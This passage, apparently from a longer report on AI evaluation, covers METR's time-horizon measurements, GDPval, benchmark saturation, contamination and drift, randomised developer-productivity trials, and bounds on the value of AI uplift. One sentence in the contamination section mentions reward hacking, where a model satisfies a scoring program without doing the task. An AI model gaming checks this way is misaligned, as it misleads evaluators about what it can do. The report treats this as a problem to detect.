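The human times come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave METR's own coding problems to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. A company that reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of its own senior engineer's time would expect far too much of the AI system.

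### What stays fixed

Both benchmarks freeze more than their tasks.

| | GDPval | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Requests that professionals wrote for the first version | Self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Human baseline | One professional's finished work for each request | Times from people who attempted the task, or an expert's estimate |
| Standard of a good result | The graders' preference on the day | A scoring program that comes with the task |

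Of these standards, only GDPval's can change by itself. A grader who has read AI-written reports all year may expect more polish than in 2025, or may have grown tired of it, so the same model could get a different score on the same requests. Graders may also recognise the AI's style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed names from the files, but Grok sometimes referred to itself, and OpenAI's models used many dashes.

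GDPval's automated grader agrees with human graders 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the human graders. But it would keep applying their 2025 standards, so if clients now want a two-page summary instead of a 20-page report, it may still reward the report.

METR's scoring programs check only what can be tested automatically, so code can pass every test even if nobody would want to maintain it. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

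### Are METR's tasks still hard enough?

METR can estimate a model's time horizon reliably only if the suite includes tasks the model fails. Otherwise, the fitted curve reaches 50% success beyond the longest tasks, and METR has few results from which to estimate how quickly it falls there.

In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, but the latest models already failed relatively few of them (METR, 2026). In February, Claude Opus 4.6 got a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's progress report for that month described the larger suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement was very noisy. The upper end of the interval is about 12 times the lower end, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the uncertainty about this model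 equals more than a year of progress.

The human completion times for the few long tasks are also less reliable, because METR more often had to guess them, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Small choices in the analysis matter more too. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

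METR responded with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

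The old suite is too easy for the newest models, while the new one is still hard enough for them, at least for now. At that rate of doubling, a suite that should last another two years must allow for 6.7 doublings. Its longest tasks would have to be about 100 times as long as a working week, or roughly two years of full-time work each. Nobody will pay several people to attempt dozens of tasks like that, so the human times for the longest tasks will increasingly be estimates.

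The November update also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, but if every model's evaluations are useless, the task can't distinguish between models, just as a saturated test can't when every model scores near the top.

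### Saturation, contamination and drift

A benchmark can stop working in three ways, and the errors don't all have the same sign.

| Failure | What has happened | Direction of the error | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum | Understates the best systems and the differences between them | Systems that users find very different get nearly the same score |
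| Contamination | The training data contained the answers | Overstates ability | Scores are higher on published tasks than on equally hard unpublished ones |
| Drift | The work has changed while scores still vary | Either way | Scores rise, but results on last month's work don't |

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better they are, so a plot of the scores alone would wrongly suggest that progress halted in late 2026. The few remaining failures are also worth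 checking, because a faulty question can decide which model ranks first on a nearly saturated test.

GDPval's score is a win rate against work by professionals, so it can barely rise once an AI system wins almost every comparison. GDPval says the score has no upper limit because the baseline could be replaced. Using a stronger AI model as the baseline would separate the systems again, but the score would no longer compare AI with people, which GDPval was built to do.

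Contamination is easiest to detect when part of a benchmark stays secret. OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's requests and kept the other 1,100 private, and METR keeps most of its tasks private for the same reason. For example, a new model might score 85% on published tasks and 70% on private ones. The published tasks might be easier, so the evaluator also needs scores from a model released before they were published. If the older model scored 50% and 48%, the gap has grown from 2 points to 15, and contamination is a likely reason for the 13-point increase. METR also checks for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. This also inflates scores, but keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent it.

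Benchmarks, like fixed task lists, can drift away from the work they are meant to represent, and scores alone can't reveal this. Suppose a consultancy's work in 2025 is 60% drafting, where AI succeeds 90% of the time, and 40% analysis, where it succeeds 50% of the time. A benchmark with the same mix gives a score of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. A year later, a better model succeeds on 95% of drafting and 60% of analysis, so the benchmark score rises to 81%. But clients now do their own drafting with AI, and the consultancy's work is 20% drafting and 80% analysis. The new model succeeds on 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67% of this work, so the consultants see AI fail more often than before, even though the benchmark score has risen by seven points. If the work had moved towards drafting instead, the old benchmark would understate the AI's usefulness.

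A gap between a benchmark and real use isn't proof of drift, because it may have been there from the start. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure these extrapolated horizons, which were converted from another index of AI ability. If the companies' figures assume staff who know the code, the difference between insiders and contractors could also account for much of the gap. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is better evidence of a problem with the trend, though it covers only a few months.

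The simplest direct test for drift is to collect 20 or 30 jobs that people finished last month, have the AI attempt them, and see whether its success rate matches its benchmark score. The sample should include jobs that people gave straight to the AI as well as jobs they did themselves, because a sample of only the latter will make the AI look worse than it is.

### When a proof no longer shows understanding

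Drift can also change what a result means. A benchmark that counts solved mathematical problems still counts them accurately, because a proof is as correct in 2026 as it was in 2020. But in 2020 a solution to a famous problem almost always meant that somebody had understood something new, which may no longer be true.

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to AI companies' use of major open problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text, in which the medallists accept that AI can now solve such problems in many fields. According to 刘 (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, they describe solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solutions used to bring new methods, which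 mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. If companies announce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems goes up, but understanding may not.

The signatories extend the argument to other intellectual work. Years of training in many professions were meant to produce understanding as well as a finished product, and AI can now supply the product directly. A good legal memo used to be reasonable evidence that a lawyer had thought about the case and could answer questions on it, but GDPval graders who compare two memos can't tell whether anyone has thought about the case or could answer those questions.

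Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in a reply included in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that understanding is what matters, but argues that the meaning of understanding, and even of a valid proof, has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and it may likewise take many people to interpret what an AI system produces. If Nguyen is right, people will come to understand the answers after a delay, so the number of solved problems would be an early sign of progress in mathematics, though still a poor measure of how much people understand today. Neither side has data on this yet.

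For its 2027 edition, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to submit a video in which one of them explains the work, as separate evidence of understanding. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video is a sensible response to drift, because a paper still shows whether the result is right but no longer shows whether its authors understand it. However, the videos take up reviewers' time, and an author could rehearse a convincing explanation with the AI system that helped write the paper.

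### Why freeze a benchmark at all

Measuring a trend or checking a forecast requires a benchmark that stays the same. Kwa and colleagues could report that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 only because they gave every model the same tasks with the same human times. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress seems to have been near the top of that range. But that result comes from the new suite, so nobody can say exactly how the forecast would have done on the old one.

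A frozen benchmark can also measure growth well even when the time horizons it gives are wrong. If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about these human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

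METR's estimates of how long tasks take people can be too short because they average only the successful attempts. People who would have needed 12 hours may give up after eight, which leaves the faster ones in the average. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the longest tasks to its best people. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the others, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

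A straight trend line also doesn't mean that each step is equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. They found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks, so a model that improves from three minutes to 30 has made a much smaller advance than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. If so, a trend line can show that models are improving, but whether the improvement is speeding up depends on the chosen scale.

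### Updating a benchmark and what it costs

Replacing the tasks fixes saturation and can reduce drift, but it takes a lot of work, because some people have to write the new tasks and others have to check them. GDPval's 1,320 requests needed about 6,600 reviews. Grading also takes time. Each model in the paper answered each of 220 requests three times, and three people graded each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each, or about a year of one expert's working time.

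Choosing new tasks can also introduce bias. Test writers who want to avoid saturation often keep only questions that current models fail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this distorts the comparison with people, because the test then covers only the AI's weak points. To represent work, test writers should draw new tasks from what people now do, including the parts that AI does easily.

Evaluators can continue a trend line across two versions of a benchmark by scoring the same models on both. METR did this when it introduced its larger suite in January, re-scoring 14 models. The remedy is the same as scoring an old and a new task list with one AI system, but for benchmarks the choice of models matters. The strongest models solve nearly everything on the old version, and the weakest may solve none of the tasks added in the longer one. Only models that score in the middle of the range on both versions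 link them usefully, so an evaluator should prepare the new version before the old one saturates.

Re-timing people who are allowed to use AI would correct the human baseline but obscure the trend in models' progress. Suppose a model's horizon rises from 8 to 16 hours in a year, measured in the old human times, while people with AI become twice as fast at the same tasks. A task that took people 16 hours now takes them 8, so the model's horizon in the new times is still 8 hours. The old times are therefore right for tracking models, while an employer who wants to know what a model would add today needs the new ones. Publishing both would require people to attempt the tasks again every year or so. Four attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the 2,529 hours of human attempts in METR's original study.

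The last remedy is to score a person and an AI system together. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what would happen if a professional asked the AI for a piece of work, checked it, and did the job alone if it wasn't good enough. If the job takes H hours without AI, checking takes R hours, and the AI's work is acceptable with probability p, the expected time is

R + (1 − p)H.

For a seven-hour job (H = 7) with one hour of checking (R = 1) and a 50% chance that the AI succeeds (p = 0.5), the expected time is 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 hours, an uplift of about 1.6. The AI saves time only if R is less than pH.

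Scoring the professional and the model as a team can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A produces acceptable work 60% of the time but its work takes two hours to check, while model B produces acceptable work 50% of the time but lays it out so clearly that checking takes half an hour. Suppose also that the professional needs seven hours to redo unacceptable work. A scores higher on the benchmark, but the professional spends an average of 2 + (0.4 × 7) = 4.8 hours per task with A and 0.5 + (0.5 × 7) = 4 hours with B.

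Asking the AI a second time helps less if it tends to fail the same jobs again. If the two attempts were independent, both would fail on a quarter of jobs, and the expected time in the first example would fall from 4.5 hours to 3.25. METR found a different pattern for GPT-5, where a third of jobs always succeed, a third always fail and a third succeed half the time. If the results follow that pattern, both attempts fail on 42% of jobs, and the expected time falls only to 4.4 hours, a saving of about five minutes. An evaluator who knows only the average success rate can't tell which case applies.

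These are calculations, as are GDPval's savings, because Patwardhan and colleagues didn't watch professionals work with the models. People accept some bad drafts and redo some good ones. A benchmark that tests teams directly would include these mistakes, but its scores would depend on the people as well as the AI. If the same people return for the next round, their extra year of practice with AI will account for part of any improvement.

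## Running trials that compare work with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks or people get the AI. With enough tasks or people, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in the results is probably due to the AI. METR started two such trials with software developers in 2025. The result of the first surprised nearly everyone. Many people no longer want to work without AI, which caused problems for the second trial and now threatens any trial of this kind.

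### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through four steps:

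1. The developer described a real piece of work, such as a bug to fix, and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. If the answer was yes, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer did the work, usually with a screen recorder running, sent the code for the project's normal review and reported the time spent.

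It matters that the description came before the coin flip. Earlier studies of real software work counted lines of code or code submissions. Those counts can go up even if nobody gets more done, because AI writes longer code or people split one job into several.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but by the developers' own forecasts they also happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues allowed for this by fitting

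log T = α + βA + δ log F + error.

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. For two tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without it. The estimated ratio was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The uplift is the inverse of this ratio, 1/1.19, or 0.84.

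The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. In a later post about how it presented these results, METR describes the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured as firmer evidence than the slowdown. One end of the interval is close to zero, but the whole interval is far from all of these predictions. A company should therefore be wary of its staff's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

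The slowdown was measured in a particular setting. These developers knew their code so well that the AI could add little, and it seemed to slow them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and, when working with AI, spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. METR also asked them to split any job longer than two hours, so the tasks were smaller than usual, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code.

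*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much the result might change if other researchers repeated the trial. If the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects in medical and economic trials do, a repeat could find that work with AI takes anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI had not improved. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66–79%. The trial's 19% slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate for other workplaces, and even less so for the AI systems of late 2026.

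### The late-2025 trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and nearly the same procedure. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
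| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The returning developers appeared to have gone from slower with AI to faster, though both of the later intervals include no change. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. They think developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial provides only very weak evidence of how much faster.

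Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision, had spread among developers during 2025. METR (2026) found that more developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. As a result, the trial was losing the tasks on which AI saved the most time.

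### How withheld tasks hide the gain

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each. With AI, the ten tasks take 63 + 6 = 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the remaining seven take 63 hours instead of 70, and the measured saving is only 10%. This happens even when the randomisation is sound, and a larger trial would only estimate that 10% more precisely.

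The apparent size of the selection effect also depends on how the time ratios are averaged. A regression on the logarithm of time, like METR's, gives their geometric mean. Across all ten tasks, that mean is 0.9^0.7 × 0.2^0.3 = 0.57, a saving of 43%, while the saving on the seven submitted tasks is still 10%.

The error is smaller if only some developers withhold tasks. If four of ten such developers withhold the three tasks AI would help with most, the trial receives 88 of the 100 tasks. Those tasks take 880 hours without AI and 666 with it, so the measured saving is 24%. METR makes a similar point about its own trial, where selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks.

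But the error can grow as AI improves. Suppose next year's system cuts five of the ten tasks to two hours and leaves the other five at nine. The true saving rises to 45%. If the developer withholds the five fast tasks, the trial compares 45 hours with AI to 50 without and again shows a 10% saving, so anyone who compared the two years would conclude that AI had stopped getting more useful.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to estimate roughly what the time saving would be with the missing tasks and developers included. The overall saving in the data was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who gained most, the estimate was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled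 the high end of the sample, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD offers this as an illustration, not a correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. Their savings could also be well above the high end of the sample, such as the 90% saved when a task goes from 20 hours to two.

An evaluator can at least check for this by recording how many people decline an invitation and why, and by having participants list all their tasks with forecasts, including the tasks they don't submit. The early-2025 trial showed that forecasts are a poor guide to the size of the AI's effect, but TFD's comparison suggests that they may help show which tasks gain more. If the forecast savings are much larger on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones, the trial's figure is probably too low.

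### The other problems, and which way they push

METR's late-2025 trial had further difficulties, and some of them could make AI look better than it was.

| Problem | Likely error in the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who rely on AI decline to take part | Too small |
| Developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most | Too small |
| Pay falls from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, since more people decline or withhold tasks |
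| Developers leave no-AI tasks unfinished | Either way |
| Developers do other work while agents run | Either way |
| The finished work differs in quality | Too small if the AI version is better, too large if it is worse |

One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. When people abandon no-AI tasks that take too long, the remaining no-AI times are too short, and AI looks less useful than it is. But if an unusually fast developer finishes only the AI tasks, AI looks more useful than it is. The early-2025 trial largely avoided this problem. Developers did not get to seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks, and among those who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%, almost the same as overall.

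Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend ten minutes writing instructions, do something else for 40 minutes while the agent works, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task took 20 minutes or 60, depending on whether the developer counts the 40 minutes in between. If the task takes an hour by hand, the agent saved either two thirds of the time or none. In the early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against screen recordings, and the two gave nearly the same slowdown (24% and 25%). Recordings are less helpful when they show a developer working on several tasks at once.

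Some developers also told METR that they had switched to kinds of tasks that suited the agents. The hours saved on those tasks may be worth less than they seem, as with the analyst's 20 extra reports.

### What other designs hold fixed

No design avoids all of these problems, so the choice depends on which omission would do the least harm.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
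| Randomise tasks | The person, who works both ways, and the description of each task | People who refuse to work without AI, and the tasks they withhold |
| Randomise people | One way of working for each person | People who refuse to give up AI altogether |
| Randomise teams | One way of working for a whole team | Teams that refuse, and small effects, since there are few teams |
| Assign set tasks | The task and the standard of a good result | The tasks people would have chosen, and knowledge of their own projects |
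| Run a short, well-paid trial | The sample, because fewer people and tasks drop out | Learning, and changes that take months |
| Stagger the rollout | Ordinary work, compared with that of colleagues who are still waiting | Anything that happens after everyone has the AI |

Randomly assigning people, instead of individual tasks, to work with or without AI removes much of the reason to hold back particular tasks. It also lets people with AI rearrange a whole week around it. However, METR expects that more developers would refuse to take part, because half of them would have to do all their work without AI.

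It also gives a less precise answer. Some developers are simply faster than others. These differences largely cancel out when everyone works both ways, but not when each person works only one way. If a trial has n tasks, with m from each person, and ρ is the correlation between times from the same person, the tasks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. METR's 57 developers did about 14 tasks each. With a correlation of 0.2, their 800 tasks would be worth only about 220. Randomising teams makes this worse, as 57 developers form perhaps ten teams. It can still be the right choice when one person's AI use affects another's work, for instance when faster coding leaves a colleague with more code to review.

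Higher pay directly reduces refusals. METR pays by the hour, so the developer with the 20-hour task would receive $900 for the 18 extra hours at the lower rate and $2,700 at the higher one. Some people who refuse the smaller sum would accept the larger. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, the average in early 2025, the higher rate would add $160,000 to the cost. Randomised trials are already very expensive, as METR (2026) notes when introducing its survey of AI use, so trials that pay generously are usually short.

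When the evaluator sets the tasks, nobody can withhold any. In a well-known trial of this kind, developers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with AI were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is nothing like this, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. The participants were also not maintaining code they had known for five years. These drawbacks are minor for comparing AI tools but serious for predicting how much an experienced team will gain.

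People assigned to the no-AI group can still refuse a set task. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes avoiding this by estimating the unaided time once and then timing people only with the latest AI. A basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, might be estimated at 80 hours of work for a person in 2022. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, by the post's estimate. As with METR's time horizons, an error in the 80 hours would not affect comparisons between models, but it would make the uplift itself wrong. If the interpreter really takes 40 hours, a reported 20-fold uplift should be 10-fold.

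Studies that use records of ordinary work don't require anyone to give up AI, but they have their own selection effect. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The results ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time people spent. METR treats them as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower. One likely reason is that people use the agent for the tasks it does well. In the example with ten tasks, transcripts of only the three fastest would give an uplift of 5, and a trial without those three would give 1.1. The uplift on all ten is 1.45.

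### When customers and the company choose the work

Selection by task is much less of a problem when workers don't choose their tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company whose human customer-support agents answer technical questions by chat. The company introduced an AI assistant for these chats in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, puts the number of agents at 5,179. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), those with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour.

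The comparison uses each group's change over time. In an invented example, agents who get the assistant go from 2.0 resolved issues an hour to 2.6, while those still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2. Something other than the assistant, perhaps an easier product, must have caused the waiting group's rise of 0.2, so the assistant's estimated effect is the remaining 0.4 of the first group's rise. This reasoning assumes that both groups would have improved equally without AI. It fails if managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

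Customers bring the problems and the company decides who gets the assistant, so an agent has little chance to save the best cases for AI. Nobody has to volunteer to work without it either, because agents still waiting for it are doing their usual job. The 14% is therefore a more trustworthy average for its setting than METR's late-2025 figures are for theirs. But the gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents, and the most skilled gained little, so a company with only veterans should expect less than 14%.

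The 14% can also go out of date if customers start solving simple problems with a chatbot and contact agents only about hard ones. Agents still waiting for the assistant may pick up good answers from colleagues who already have it, which would make its effect look smaller.

The result may not extend to other customer service work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved interactions with customers but not how well their problems were resolved. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents. An evaluator who measured only the quality of the conversation would have judged the AI a success.

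### Choosing what to count

Staggered rollouts also work with whole companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms and the dates on which firms adopted AI coding tools. After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and submitted code for review 23% more often. But the number of issues they resolved rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. This measure includes work only once it is in use. Reviews also took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

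These outcomes have a weakness that METR avoided by fixing tasks in advance. The number of resolved issues might have stayed level because each issue had become bigger. Chen and Stratton therefore predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed. Other evaluators who count finished work can use the same check, but it is only as reliable as the predictions.

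The measured gain may be smaller the further an outcome is from the step that AI speeds up. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. All three figures can be right, so a trial's protocol should name the main outcome before anyone sees the data and is tempted to pick the largest figure.

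### Comparing one AI with another

Once a staggered rollout ends, no colleagues without AI remain for comparison. METR's newest design does not use such a group. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR gave all participants the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. It randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

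Nobody had to work without AI or had reason to withhold a task, so the main problems of the late-2025 trial don't arise. Counting active human hours also avoids arguments about the time an agent spends running by itself. This is close to the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to pay for a newer model.

The 1.8 figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as working without AI if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed on this task, or 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had no effect. The speed-up may also depend on the target people have to reach, since one model might be better at the easy early improvements and the other at the late ones. The figure comes from a single task with a result that a clock can measure, so a company would want to repeat the comparison on a few of its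 own jobs.

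## Converting time saved into value when people change what they do

A trial can show that AI halves the time a task takes, but an employer usually wants to know how much more valuable the person's work becomes. The answers differ because people who get a faster way to do one task tend to do more of it and less of something else. The analyst who went from five reports a week to 25 had an uplift of 1.25 on the old mix of work and 2 on the new mix, and the benefit to the employer probably lay between the two. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a note for METR, prove that under certain conditions it has to. They compare three measures:

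- Uplift on old tasks is the time that people's pre-AI tasks take without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI, whether or not those tasks use it.
- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI, after changing what they do, divided by the value of what they produced before.

Their result is

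uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours that one unit of a task takes without and with AI, and let x₀ and x₁ be the number of units a person does before and after getting it. Summing over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁.

Neither formula includes the value of the work, so an evaluator can calculate both from counts and times. The hardest number to get is t₀ for the new tasks. Nobody does these tasks without AI any more, and some have never been done without it, so someone has to estimate it.

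METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. A document takes an hour to write, and so does a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. Before AI, the engineer does four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

- Uplift on old tasks: (4 + 4) / (4 + 2) = 8/6, or +33%.
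- Uplift on new tasks: (4 + 8) / (4 + 4) = 12/8, or +50%.

The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or +41%. With this formula, the engineer does best by splitting the day equally between the two, both before and after AI.

### Why value lies between the two

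The proof compares the engineer's choice with a mix they could have chosen but didn't. With AI, the old day's work takes six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of everything, or 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, which would be worth 33% more than the old day. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, and value has risen by at least 33%.

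The upper limit comes from the choice the engineer made before AI. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two thirds of it, or 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. The engineer preferred four of each, so the old day was worth at least two thirds of the new one, which means the new day is worth at most 1.5 times the old one. This argument doesn't use the square root formula, so it applies to any engineer who picks the best mix, whatever the engineer values.

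Economists have long used the same reasoning to measure the cost of living, using prices where Cunningham and Whitfill use hours. A Laspeyres index compares the cost of last year's shopping at new and old prices, and a Paasche index does the same for this year's shopping. In the engineer's case, the Laspeyres index is 6/8 = 0.75 and the Paasche index is 8/12 = 0.67. Uplift on old tasks is one divided by the Laspeyres index, and uplift on new tasks is one divided by the Paasche index. The Laspeyres index overstates the cost of living because it ignores that shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true cost of living, meaning the cost of staying equally well off, lies between the two indexes.

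If people don't change their mix of tasks, the range shrinks to a single number, and a fixed task list is all an evaluator needs. For example, an engineer who had to write exactly one document for every pull request would finish 5⅓ of each per day, and all three measures would be +33%.

METR thinks the developers in its trials probably chose tasks partway between the old and new mixes, so a measured saving may match neither bound.

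### When the ordering fails

The result assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task. Suppose the engineer believes that AI speeds up pull requests, but it actually halves the time for documents and doesn't speed up pull requests at all. The engineer shifts time to pull requests, completing two documents in one hour and seven pull requests in seven. Uplift on old tasks is 8 / (2 + 4) = 1.33, but uplift on new tasks is only (2 + 7) / 8 = 1.13, so the order has reversed. Value has dropped from 4 to √(2 × 7) = 3.74, a loss of 6%, although the AI is useful and the engineer uses it every day. A mistake this large may be unusual, but the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

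People may also have good reasons to choose a mix that isn't the most valuable today. METR mentions that people may use AI on a task to learn what it can do, and that it is difficult to give people the right incentives. If a company rewards staff for using AI, for example, they will probably use it on some tasks where it doesn't help.

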